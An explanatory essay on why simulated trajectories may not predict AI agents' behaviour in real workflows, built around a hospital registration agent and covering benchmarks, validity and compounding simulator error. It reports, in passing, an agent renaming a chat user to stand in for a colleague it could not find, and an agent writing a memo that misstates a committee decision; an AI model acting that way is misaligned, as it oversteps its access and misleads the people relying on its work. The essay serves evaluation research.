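# Situated and embodied evaluation of AI agents: why simulated trajectories may not predict behaviour in real workflows

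## What an agent evaluation is meant to predict

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It acts, receives the result and acts again until the task ends. Developers and buyers judge agents mostly by simulation. They give the agent a scripted scene or a copy of some software, often with another language model playing the customer or colleague, and count how often it finishes the job. Situated evaluation judges the agent while people use it, with the tools and constraints of its real setting. How well simulated results predict what happens there depends a good deal on what one wants to know.

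Suppose a hospital wants an agent to register patients arriving in its emergency department. The agent asks each patient for their name, date of birth and reason for coming, looks for an existing record, opens a new one if there is none, and passes the patient on to the triage nurse, who decides how urgent the case is. The vendor has tested the agent on 300 simulated arrivals. The agent registered 273 of them (91%) correctly and never mixed up two patients' records. The hospital has to decide what it can conclude from these results.

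An AI agent combines a model with a scaffold, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and limits, such as a rule that it may search the patient index but not delete from it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats the model and scaffold as a single thing under test. So if the hospital's IT staff write their own prompt or shorten a time limit, they are running an agent that the vendor never tested.

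Each of the 300 runs left a trajectory, the ordered record of what the agent observed and did during the task. The guide distinguishes this from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. For example, an agent can write "you are registered" when no record exists. The vendor's trajectories were simulated trajectories, because the patients were simulated users (language models instructed to play patients), the record system was a copy, and wrong entries harmed nobody. In the real department, registration is part of a workflow, a sequence of dependent tasks that people and software share. The triage nurse, the bed manager and the billing office all rely on what the agent entered.

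### From scripted text to ordinary use

An agent can be tested in several stages between the vendor's office and the emergency department, each replacing something simulated with something real. The simplest test is scripted text, in which the tester describes a scene and the agent writes what it would do, without running any tools. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (Bai, Ding and Taylor, 2026) tests agents this way on emergency-department registration and eleven other healthcare tasks. Sandboxed software gives the agent working tools on a copy of the real system, so the tester can check whether the record exists. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) cites a medical example, MedAgentBench, in which agents work in a running electronic health record system.

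Some sandboxes add simulated people for the agent to talk to, and sometimes a whole simulated institution. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) describes one simulator that models a digital hospital, including free beds, staff workload and equipment status.

In the next stage, the agent registers real patients on live systems under supervision, and a clerk approves each entry before it reaches the record. The count of correct registrations now measures the agent and the clerk together. If the clerk corrects one entry in ten, the hospital cannot tell from that count how the agent would do alone. In ordinary use, the clerk does other work and nobody checks each entry.

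These steps measure realism, which differs from difficulty and autonomy, though published scales often mix the three. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey, sorts medical benchmarks into three levels, and its top level includes agents that run a whole workflow in either real or simulated record systems. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) separates these three properties better. It covers long real-world tasks that evaluators run once or a few times and judge mainly by reading the logs closely. The presence of live users and services is only one of the five dimensions it uses to classify these tests, and it still counts one long programming project inside a sandbox as an open-world evaluation.

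Other industries also test in stages. In *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point to the staged testing that precedes clinical trials and to aircraft, which engineers first fly in simulation. In both cases, the early stages save lives. The researchers also note that a drug's side effects and unplanned uses often come to light only after release, so manufacturers and health providers must keep reporting them.

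Whether a setting is real is also separate from whether the agent has a body. An agent that sorts email in a working office is situated but has no body. Colleagues depend on the messages, and a mistake wastes somebody's afternoon. A robot that carries supplies around a laboratory copy of a ward is embodied, since it senses and acts on the physical world, but it is not situated, because no patient is waiting for the supplies. *HODAgent* (2026) is even further from a real workplace, since its humanoid robot moves inside a physics simulator and a language model plays the person it serves. The registration agent, on a screen at the real front desk, would be situated but not embodied, while a delivery robot on a working ward would be both.

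### Three predictions

The hospital might want to know which of two agents is better, how often the one it buys will succeed, or whether that agent will ever take a particular harmful action, such as adding one patient's allergies to another patient's record. A simulation can provide good evidence on one of these questions and poor evidence on another.

Comparing two agents is usually easiest, because both face the same flaws in the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the simulated arrivals are routine and 10% are difficult (no papers, little English, too much pain to talk), while in the real department half are difficult. Suppose too that each agent handles each type of patient as well in the real department as in the simulation.

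| Agent | Success with routine arrivals | Success with difficult arrivals | Overall success in simulation | Overall success in the department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 55% | 91% | 75% |
| B | 90% | 50% | 86% | 70% |
| C | 85% | 35% | 80% | 60% |

The simulation ranks the three agents correctly but overstates every success rate by 16 to 20 points, even though the agents behave the same way in both settings. If an agent must succeed 80% of the time to save the hospital's clerks any work, all three qualify in simulation but none does in the department. The ranking is the same in both settings only because A beats B, and B beats C, with both routine and difficult patients. A fourth agent, D, that registers 90% of routine arrivals and 70% of difficult ones would score 88% in simulation, behind A, but 80% in the department, ahead of A.

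*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested whether an agent's results on part of a benchmark could predict its result on the whole, across eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds. The forecasts predicted agents' ranks better than their scores. The best Spearman correlations for rank, which equal 1 when two orderings agree and are near 0 when they are unrelated, stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. R², the share of the variation in scores that the forecast accounts for, fell from 0.90 in an easy test to 0.65 when the agents used a scaffold that the forecast had not drawn on.

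A 2025 competition for agents that manage industrial equipment came out messier. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, compared teams' scores on 11 public scenarios with their scores on 11 hidden ones about unfamiliar equipment. Where teams competed on planning, the order roughly held (a correlation of 0.69) but the average fell by 11.3 points. Where they competed on execution, the average slipped by only 1.4 points and the order dissolved, with a correlation of −0.13. The public leader dropped from 73% to 45%, while two other teams rose from 45% to 64%. I would not lean hard on the execution result, though: 

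thirteen teams took part, a single scenario was worth nine points, and Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, put the 95% interval for that correlation at roughly −0.64 to 0.45. Both comparisons also set one batch of test tasks against another. Neither reached a workplace.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) compares an agent trained on simulated patients with its base model under somewhat more realistic conditions. Thirty-two psychiatrists acted as standardized patients in 60 matched pairs of text consultations, each playing the same patient to both models. Independent raters using a clinical rubric scored the trained agent higher in 46 of the 60 pairs. But it took a median of 60 turns, compared with 8 for the base model, so a department with a queue might prefer the base model.

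To plan staffing, the hospital needs the success rate itself. At 200 arrivals a day, a 91% rate means 18 botched registrations and a 75% rate means 50. If errors are independent, an agent with a 75% rate has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of registering a family of three without an error. A simulated rate can be too high or too low. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks overstate ability because developers can train for any task precise enough to test, and understate it when an agent fails on something incidental, like a rate limit, that a person could resolve quickly.

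The claim that the agent never mixes up records is much harder to support. If it mixes them up with probability p at each arrival, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 1%. At a hospital with 73,000 arrivals a year, the vendor's result is therefore compatible with nearly two mix-ups a day. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a set of 300 runs would show no mix-ups 97% of the time, but the hospital should expect about seven a year. These estimates assume that simulated arrivals resemble real ones.

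Simulation lets the tester create dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. If mix-ups happen when two patients share a name and a birthday, the tester can stage 300 such pairs. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, recommends simulation partly because it allows repeatable tests of unsafe or infrequent situations. Although one mix-up proves that the agent can make that mistake in the staged scene, a clean result covers only the scenes that somebody thought to stage. The tester also has to read the trajectories because, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns, an agent can earn a high score while harmful steps along the way go unnoticed. For example, an agent might open three other patients' files before it finds the right one and still complete the registration perfectly.

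### Three kinds of validity

Construct validity concerns whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose the vendor's score is labelled "safe registration", but the grader checks only that every field is filled in, so an agent that invents a phone number gets full marks. Such faults are fairly common. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) assessed ten widely used agent benchmarks and found problems that could misstate performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

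Ecological validity is how closely the test setting resembles the real one, including details such as queues, noise and a record system that logs people out. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from conferences up to 2024 and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Predictive validity is how well a test result forecasts the outcome people use it to forecast. Close resemblance to the real workplace does not guarantee it. A perfect replica of the hospital department, with actors as patients, would predict little about safety if the grader only counted how many fields the agent filled in. A written quiz on identity checks looks nothing like a hospital, but it would have predictive validity if agents that did well on it later mixed up fewer records. Establishing predictive validity therefore requires data on those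 later outcomes.

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel and colleagues propose to rank agents by predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between rank inside the test and rank outside it. This measure suits a buyer choosing between agents. But the test in the invented table would score a perfect 1 for agents A, B and C even though it gets every success rate wrong, so a high score doesn't show that a test can guide staffing decisions, still less predict rare harm. They also say the existing evidence is too thin to confirm their position.

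It therefore makes little sense to call a simulation valid without saying what it is meant to predict. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) takes this view from the psychologist Samuel Messick, who attached validity to the inferences people draw from a test score, not to the test itself. An example from medicine is the UVA/Padova simulator, a computer model of people with type 1 diabetes, which regulators accepted for a restricted purpose, according to *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026). *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly limits its claims. It presents its simulated episodes as a layer between static benchmarks and studies of real workflows, and says that they do not measure clinical outcomes.

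Based on the vendor's 300 runs, the hospital could reasonably shortlist the agent, provided that rival agents faced the same arrivals. It could not yet plan staffing around the 91% figure or tell patients that mix-ups will not happen. To do either, it would need to know how earlier simulated scores compared with results at a real desk, and *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) finds that developers rarely make such comparisons.

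## How simulated trajectories are built and what they can show

To make its 300 simulated arrivals, the vendor could have scripted them, built a copy of the record system, had a language model invent the system's replies, or generated a whole department with its own staff and history. Each method gives the agent different ways to go wrong.

### Scripted updates

Scripted text takes the least work to set up because it needs no software. After each answer from the model, the tester sends the next part of the script, along with the exchange so far, until the script runs out. In the resulting trajectory, the observations are prewritten text and the actions are paragraphs.

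Bai and colleagues reproduce one such run at a registration desk. In the first update, a data transfer has timed out once, and the recommended action is a retry. The patient calmly explains that they have cut a finger badly while cooking, and three people are waiting. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, plans to retry the transfer and carry on. In the second update, the transfer has timed out again, the patient's bandage is soaked, and other terminals have the same fault. The agent plans to have triage staff assess the patient immediately and to switch to the minimal registration procedure for outages. In the third update, the system has failed completely, no manual procedure is available, and the patient has waited 20 minutes and has a numb hand. There is no information on whether triage staff got the message. The researchers had scripted the failure, so no plan could have prevented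 it.

### Software replicas with automatic checks

In a software replica, or sandbox, the agent's actions have effects, so code can compare the result with the correct one. WorkBench, a 2024 test of office tasks, does this with five small databases, including a calendar, an inbox and a customer list. It has 690 tasks and gives the agent 26 tools. The agent passes a task if the databases end up in the right state, whatever route it takes and even if it corrects its own mistakes on the way.

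Errors in the answer key make this kind of grading unfair. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports a task in which the agent was told to push a meeting back two hours, although the new time would break the prompt's rule against meetings ending after 6pm. Models that correctly refused failed under the old key. Fixing this and other errors raised GPT-4's score from 49% to 57%, with no change to the model.

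In *The Agent Company*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built a more elaborate replica, an imaginary software firm. On their own machines, they ran open-source programs for code, documents, project tracking and chat, which they filled with data from real software projects and material they invented. They could reset everything between runs. The agent could message simulated colleagues, played by language models, for information missing from its instructions. To choose which jobs to cover, the researchers looked for US occupations with many workers and high pay. Registered nurses qualified, but the team left them out because so much of their work is physical. Writing and checking the 175 tasks took about 3,000 hours.

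Each task has checkpoints worth points, and the score gives half its weight to those points and half to finishing the job:

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if every checkpoint passes, otherwise 0)

In one task, the agent had to manage a software team's current batch of work. It moved the unfinished items to the next batch and notified the people responsible. Then it downloaded the code but failed to run the required check, and never shared a report. It earned four of the eight points and a score of 25%. Programs grade most checkpoints, but 51 of the tasks also use a language model to judge things like whether a report is clear.

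In a later revision of the paper, the best agent used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and finished 30.3% of the tasks. A buyer can learn more from some of the failures than from that figure. One agent, unable to find the right colleague on the chat system, renamed another user to match. A scripted test would probably not reveal this, because the agent needed a chat system that let it rename people. The simulated colleagues caused few problems. Xu and colleagues examined the 41 tasks that used them and found one faulty run, but did not compare the simulated colleagues with real ones.

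The best completion rate on WorkBench rose from 43% in 2024 to 97.7% in June 2026, while the share of tasks with harmful side effects, such as sending an email to the wrong person, fell from 26% to 1.9%. Styles and Miller still call the completion rate an optimistic estimate of reliability in real use, because a real inbox holds thousands of old messages and spam. The tasks and answers have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training.

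Agents fail more often in harder replicas. *BizAgentBench* (2026) requires an agent to reach the goal, follow a prescribed process and respect a set of protections. Claude Opus 5 met all these requirements in 64.0% of its runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%. But GPT-6 Sol attempted each task three times and succeeded every time on only 40% of the tasks.

### Tools whose replies a model invents

A replica can take months to build, whereas an emulated tool may need only a paragraph in which the tester describes it. The tool might, for example, search the patient index by name and date of birth. No index exists, so when the agent calls the tool, a second language model generates a plausible reply from the description and the run so far.

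ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues published in 2024, is an early example. Bai and colleagues credit this kind of sandbox with exposing risky actions when instructions are incomplete. Suppose a clerk tells the registration agent to clean up duplicate records without saying which to keep. The tester can use an emulated record system to quickly find out whether the agent asks first or starts deleting.

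The weakness of emulation is that the tool's responses can be inconsistent. In a replica, a patient record that the agent creates at step 3 still exists at step 12 because a database stores it. With an emulated tool, the second model has only the text of the run to work from, and it might reply that no such patient exists. If the agent then creates a duplicate, the tester can't fairly count that as the agent's error. Emulation is therefore better for finding dangerous actions, which the tester can then check in a replica, than for estimating how often an agent succeeds.

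### Whole simulated offices

Real work rarely starts from scratch, so some researchers now also generate the work environment in which a task begins. *MiniCorp* (2026) describes a trade-off in workplace tests. Those with the most realistic tasks tend to end after a single document, while those in which an agent runs a business for months use a small, handmade environment.

Ge, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation*, tried to make their simulations both long and detailed. They start with a short description of an invented person, such as a financial adviser. A language model expands it into a profile covering the person's projects, colleagues and file-naming habits. The model uses the profile to plan a computer's folders and files, recording which files build on which. It then creates the files in order of those dependencies,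 so that a later spreadsheet can reuse figures from an earlier one.

Next, a setup agent invents about a month of work and several colleagues, some of whom hold documents that the user has to ask for. A second agent plays the user. It plans each week, works one day at a time, and starts each day by reading its log and any new replies. The team ran this simulation on 1,000 computers. An average run took 2,272 turns and 8.6 hours and included 31 exchanges with colleagues. On the 100 computers the researchers graded, most scores fell between 60% and 80%.

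The record of one adviser's month contains two failures that no test ending after one document could have caught. In the first, an investment committee voted to cut the emerging-market share of a portfolio from 12% to 10%, but the agent wrote a memo instructing advisers to tell clients that the share was rising. In the second, a colleague warned the agent not to submit a workbook until it had corrected three figures. Two days later, the agent sent her a blank message, and it never made the corrections.

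Ge and colleagues built these computers mainly to improve agents. They turned lessons from 900 of them into written advice for each occupation, and agents with the advice did better on 83 of the other 100. The advice also helped on GDPval, an outside test of professional tasks, where the same model won 105 comparisons with the advice and lost 67. This is decent evidence that lessons from one simulation carry over to a different test, but it doesn't show that they carry over to real workplaces. Anthropic's Claude models set the objectives, did the work and graded it, so a shared blind spot could go unnoticed at every stage. The researchers say that the files are too clean and that the simulated colleagues mostly wait for messages, whereas real colleagues have work of their own.

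*AutoBuddy* (2026) avoids part of this problem by computing the correct answers with code. In its example, three training runs finish at an AI lab that allows comparisons only between runs trained on the same data. Since the generator created both the runs and the rule, code can determine which comparisons are allowed without using a model.

An agent's score also depends on which files the simulation's builder gives it. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) recreates a pharmaceutical company from records that a real firm donated. In half the runs, the agent received only the files that an expert had picked for the task, usually about nine. In the other half, it received all the files that the employee could see, which numbered in the hundreds. Agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria with the selected files and 68.0% with all of them. When they found the right evidence, they did about equally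 well in both conditions, so the difference came from how well they searched.

Swapping one expert's selection for another's changed the result on the same task by 6.6 points on average. The ranking of the three agents stayed the same, but using the selected files reduced Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6 from 14.2 points to 7.7. The study had only eight tasks, and the 95% interval for the 8.7-point overall difference is 1.0 to 15.6. Even so, it would be useful for a hospital comparing two vendors' scores to ask who selected the files.

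### A scripted study of 120 healthcare trajectories

The bleeding patient example comes from a larger study in which Bai and colleagues examined how agents behave as problems accumulate. Its twelve tasks are set in an emergency department, long-term rehabilitation and a sleep clinic, and draw on needs described by healthcare staff and other stakeholders. Each task has three stages, with light, medium and heavy challenge. At every stage, the script adds a technical problem, news from the person the agent is serving, and news about queues or staffing, while the earlier problems stay unsolved. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each went through every task five times, producing 120 trajectories in total. At each stage, the model wrote an action plan and an internal assessment of the situation.

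The researchers were interested in two qualities that a completion rate does not capture. Operational resilience is an agent's capacity to revise blocked work, save any progress it can and make the state of the task clear to the people who need to know. Considerate participation means adapting with regard for the people affected, the limits of the agent's role and the surrounding workflow. An agent could finish a registration quickly and still do badly on considerate participation if it left a nurse to fix the problems it caused.

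The table gives the number of action plans, out of 120 at each stage, that showed each pattern.

| Pattern in the action plan | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries the original task or finds another route | 104 | 59 | 31 |
| Seeks human support | 10 | 111 | 120 |
| Depends on a person to complete the core task | 0 | 54 | 88 |
| Gives an identifiable role or team a concrete job | 5 | 59 | 62 |
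| Acts beyond the agent's nominal role | 6 | 23 | 49 |

The rise from 0 to 54 to 88 partly reflects the script, which removes the agent's options as it goes. Once the computers are down and no manual procedure is available, relying on a person is sensible. The more interesting result is that all 120 heavy-stage plans sought human support, but 58 of them did not give an identifiable role or team a concrete job. One medium-stage plan likewise told clinic staff that errors had affected several discharges without asking anyone to do anything about them.

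The researchers draw five deployment dilemmas from these patterns, including the following three. An agent that keeps retrying can fix a fault or waste time while a patient bleeds, so a hospital has to decide how many retries are enough. The agent's attention to a patient can be supportive, but it can also be intrusive, particularly if the agent keeps asking about symptoms and the patient does not know who will see the answers. An agent that is flexible about its role can help in a crisis but can also overstep.

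Disclosure is difficult because staff need to know what the agent can't do but have little use for a running commentary. At the heavy stage, 62 internal assessments and 34 action plans stated a limit on the agent's own abilities. Escalation can pass a problem to someone able to solve it or just add to that person's load. The researchers say a good transfer needs a specific recipient, a clear request, the evidence, a continuing duty for the agent and an acknowledgement. They let the people who do and receive the work decide the acceptable limits in all five cases.

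The design can't show whether any of these plans would have worked. The agents executed nothing, so a plan to store a patient's details locally counts as a way to continue even if the software has nowhere to put them. A good plan also couldn't improve what happened next. Even if it would have brought a nurse at the second stage in a real department, no nurse comes in the script, and the agent faces a third stage that it might have prevented.

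The codes also record whether a pattern appears, not whether the behaviour was right. When the registration agent told the patient to keep firm pressure on the bandage, the researchers coded this as acting beyond its role because it was giving first aid. Many nurses would probably welcome that advice, but dangerous medical advice would have received the same code, so the figure of 49 is not a count of errors. One author assigned all the codes and another reviewed them, which is a weaker check than having two people code independently. The 120 trajectories cover only twelve tasks, so they provide less evidence about other hospital work than a reader might expect from their number.

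### The case for simulation

A hospital that staged the heavy version of the registration task with real patients would have to disable its computers with eight people in the queue, two of them possibly urgent, and leave someone bleeding for 20 minutes. It would have to do this ten times to match the study. No hospital could justify that, but real outages happen, and it would be reckless to let the first one be the agent's first test. Without simulation, there would usually be no evidence of how an agent handles hazards like these until something went wrong.

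Simulation also makes causes easier to identify. If two agents do the same real job in different weeks, one may get better results only because its week was quieter. Hua and Lian rebuilt their simulated company three times and confirmed that every file matched. They then changed only the material available to the agent, so they could trace the fall in scores to searching. A working company changes by the hour, which would have made such a clean comparison impossible.

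Bai and colleagues used the same freedom to separate sources of pressure that tend to arrive together in a real department. They had the models fill in a standard workload questionnaire and treated the answers as prompted output, not as evidence of feelings. Between the light and heavy stages, reported workload rose by 26.3 points out of 100 with technical problems alone, 30.0 with news from the patient added, and 36.5 with queues and staffing added too.

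Testers can plant known errors in a simulation and check whether the agent catches them. Ge and colleagues gave a simulated client an account summary listing 18% in international holdings, although the individual positions came to 16.3%, and the agent noticed. In a real office, an error that everyone misses goes unrecorded. Researchers can also inject failures to rule out an explanation. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of healthcare robot teams that did this, in which coordination problems persisted even when the agents had an exhaustive knowledge base, so more documentation would not have solved them.

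Simulated tests are also cheap to repeat. At the prices Styles and Miller estimate, running all 690 WorkBench tasks costs about $245 with Claude Fable 5, the best performer, and about $2 with Qwen3.5, a much weaker open model. A hospital with a similar test could rerun it whenever someone edited the agent's prompt. For instance, the hospital could instruct the agent to address every urgent request to the charge nurse, then repeat the same outage. If the agent still called for help without saying who should do what, the hospital would have good reason to keep it away from patients.

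## Why small errors in a simulation matter more in long tasks

Suppose the vendor's copy of the record system gives the same reply as the hospital's own system 99 times in 100. That is close enough for a task that takes one query. But registering a patient might take 20 steps, each consisting of one action and the reply to it, and resolving a disputed duplicate record might take 100.

The concern about long tasks is that each simulated reply differs slightly from the real one, and these differences accumulate over the trajectory. The agent chooses each action based on the last reply, so a different reply can lead to a different action, which brings a different reply again.

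Simulated replies differ from real ones, and the size of the difference depends on the setting. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to simulate several text environments, then compared each predicted reply with the original program's. One trained model matched 99.9% of replies exactly in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, but only 79% in WebShop, an imitation online shop. Simulated people introduce further errors. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that they volunteer more information and push back less than real users.

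Many mismatches are harmless, however, and text comparisons are bad at spotting the harmful ones. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) deleted either irrelevant content from an environment's reply or the one object the agent needed. Replies missing irrelevant content scored 0.80 on word overlap, while those missing the needed object scored 0.96, because the second deletion removed fewer words. Similarly, a search page that omits ten irrelevant patients would score lower than one that omits only the patient the agent needs.

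*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how one wrong reply from a simulator can change the rest of a run. An agent playing ALFWorld tried to put down a tissue box with a command that the game does not support. The language model simulating the game returned a message that the box was in place, so the agent carried on and the run ended in success. In the original game, the command would have done nothing and the agent would still have been holding the box.

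The error per step can also grow during a run. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) reports that simulators that generate text word by word passed 96.1% of checks on the simulated state in the first five steps, but 89.4% after step 25. Tests of single steps miss this growth. *MCP-Persona* (2026), for example, compared simulated versions of 14 office tools with the real ones, resetting the simulator before each call to the exact state that preceded the real call. This fairly measures the error of one step, but the resets remove any errors that would have accumulated from earlier steps.

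### A ceiling on the gap

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the real record system times out on 3% of queries and its simulated copy on 2%, and they otherwise behave alike, the distance is 1%.

Suppose that after any history and any action, the simulated and real replies are within a distance e of each other. Now imagine running the agent in both settings side by side, using the same random draws for its choices. A standard construction, a coupling, draws the two replies together so that they agree with probability at least 1 − e. While the two runs are identical, the agent has seen the same history in both and takes the same action, so the same reasoning applies to the next step. After T steps, the runs are still identical with probability at least (1 − e)ᵀ. Identical runs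 have identical outcomes, so for any outcome A:

|P(A in simulation) − P(A in reality)| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ

With e at 1%, the limit is 18% at 20 steps and 63% at 100.

This is a worst-case limit. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the same rate of decay and constructs a case that reaches the limit. In the hospital example, the real system would have a 1% chance at each step of permanently locking the agent out, while the simulated copy would never do so. An agent that always succeeded in simulation would then finish only 37% of its 100-step tasks in the department. The gap is this large only if every difference between the copy and the real system is irreversible and pushes the result in the same direction.

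The bound is related to the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) for programs that learn by building a model of their surroundings. If the model's probabilities and payoffs are accurate enough, any fixed way of choosing actions earns nearly the same total payoff in the model as in reality. The required accuracy rises with the length of the task, but only polynomially.

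When the agent can earn reward at every step, an early divergence affects the total more than a late one. With one point available per step, 100 steps and e at 1%, the usual version of the lemma limits the gap to 49.5 points, and Lobel and Parr's version lowers that limit to 36.6. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version that averages the error over the situations the agent reaches in the model. By that measure, a badly copied billing screen adds no error if the agent never opens it in the model.

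Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, found a similar problem in programs that learn by copying an expert. There the divergence starts with the program's own mistake, which can lead it into a situation the expert never met, where it has no examples to follow. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put the worst case at T²ε mistakes over T steps, where ε is the error rate in situations the expert meets. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes, whereas multiplying the rate by the number of steps gives 0.1.

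### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose the registration agent gets each simulated step right 99.5% of the time and one failed step ruins the task. It would finish 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, of 100-step tasks in simulation.

In the real department, but not in the copy, there is a 1% chance at each step that a colleague has the same record open and the system rejects the agent's changes. If half of these rejections end the task, the chance of success per step falls to 0.995 × 0.995, and the agent finishes 37% of tasks. If the agent recovers from nine in ten rejections, it finishes 55%.

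| Steps in the task | Success in simulation | Success in the department, recovering from half of locked records | Success in the department, recovering from nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 82% | 89% |
| 100 | 61% | 37% | 55% |
| 200 | 37% | 13% | 30% |

At 100 steps, the ceiling allows a gap of up to 63 points, but the gap here is 24 points with poor recovery and 6 with good recovery. The hospital can't use the simulation to predict which gap to expect, because the agent never encountered a locked record in the simulation. A narrow gap on a very long task also doesn't show that the simulator is accurate. With poor recovery, the gap peaks at 25 points for tasks of about 138 steps, then shrinks because the agent fails most longer tasks in both settings.

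### Wrong frequencies and missing situations

A simulation can include every situation that matters and still get their frequencies wrong. In the invented comparison of agents earlier, 10% of simulated arrivals were difficult, but 50% of real ones were. A hospital that knows both percentages can correct agent A's score without rerunning the simulation. It counts each difficult arrival 5 times (50% ÷ 10%) and each routine one 0.56 times (50% ÷ 90%). This lowers the estimate from 91% to the correct 75%.

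Reweighting gets harder when the simulation misstates the frequency of difficulties at every step. Suppose each of ten steps is difficult 10% of the time in simulation and 50% of the time in reality. About a quarter of real runs will then contain exactly five difficult steps, but the vendor should expect fewer than one such run in 300 simulated runs. If one did appear, it would need a weight of about 165, so the estimate would depend heavily on what happened in that run.

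If a locked record never occurs in simulation, no weight can correct for its absence, because the formula would divide by zero. A simulator made from a language model can also hide the gap, because it generates a plausible reply even when it has no basis for one. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes this as hallucination drift. As the agent explores states absent from the simulator's training, the simulator's replies diverge from those of any real environment.

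Kearns and Singh handle unfamiliar states in a way that a tester could copy. In their reduced model, any move into a state the learner doesn't yet know well leads to a dead end with no reward. Rewards are never negative, so the total in the reduced model can't exceed the true total. The hospital could likewise count every locked record as a failed task, which gives a success rate of 22% over 100 steps. Ignoring locked records gives 61%, so the true rate lies between the two. To calculate even this wide range, the hospital must observe how often records lock in the real department.

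Once someone reports the problem, the vendor can add locked records to the copy and test recovery directly. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows why waiting for such events is inefficient. Some of its criteria depended on triggers such as an insult or a broken promise. These rarely arose in ordinary simulated sessions, so judges reading the logs often had nothing to score. An evaluator that created the triggers on demand did better, but it could create only those it had criteria for.

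### Why a recording cannot replace a simulator

Recordings of real work avoid this problem, because every reply in them is genuine, but only while the agent does what the recorded person did. If a clerk found a patient by searching for a date of birth and the agent searches for the surname, the recording has no reply to that search. An agent that matches the recorded action 95% of the time at each step has only a 36% chance of matching all of the first 20 steps.

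*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) returns an error when an agent makes a call that doesn't match a recorded one. It allows extra calls and some changes of order, but scores an entirely new route as a failure, even if the route would have worked. The benchmark can also run against live services, but its leaderboard doesn't use them because a model's result would then depend on the day of the test. Using recorded calls makes the comparison repeatable but penalises agents that find a better way.

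Another option is to put the agent back on the recorded path after each departure. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) proposes a version of this for agents that operate phones. When the agent's action matches the record, its own reasoning stays in the history it sees at the next step. When the action doesn't match, the recorded step goes into the history instead. An agent that opened the wrong patient's file would therefore be returned to the right one, and the tester wouldn't learn whether it had noticed the mistake.

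*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a second simulation lemma, in which the error depends on both the model's inaccuracy and how far the tested agent's behaviour differs from the behaviour that produced the data. A simulation built from recordings of hospital clerks therefore becomes less reliable as an agent's way of working departs from theirs, and agents that work in new ways are the ones the hospital most needs to test.

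Recordings are more useful for checking a simulator. *Trace2Eval* (2026) rebuilds a coding agent's workspace from the record of its work, repeats the original tool calls in order and compares the results with the recorded ones. If the results differ, other agents repair the files or software and run the sequence again. A new agent can then choose its own actions in the rebuilt workspace, but the check covers only the actions the first agent took.

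### Recovery, cancellation and rankings

Long and colleagues measured how far simulated runs diverge from real ones. They ran an agent in an original text game and in a simulated version, then repeated the simulated run's actions in the original. They compared a simulator that works from a prompt with their own, Trace2Env, which draws on past runs and keeps an explicit account of the current state. The tests covered 100 tasks in ALFWorld and 40 in SciWorld, a game of science experiments.

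| Game and simulator | Success in the original | Success in simulation | Success when simulated actions are repeated in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompted | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, prompted | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

The agent succeeded on 93% of tasks when it played the original game directly, compared with 3% for the replayed actions, because it could see that a command had failed and try another, which a fixed list of actions cannot do. The success rate in the prompted simulator was only four points away from that 93%, even though almost none of its successful trajectories would have worked in the original game. The simulator therefore gave a decent estimate of the success rate, but anyone reading its logs to learn how the agent worked would have been badly misled.

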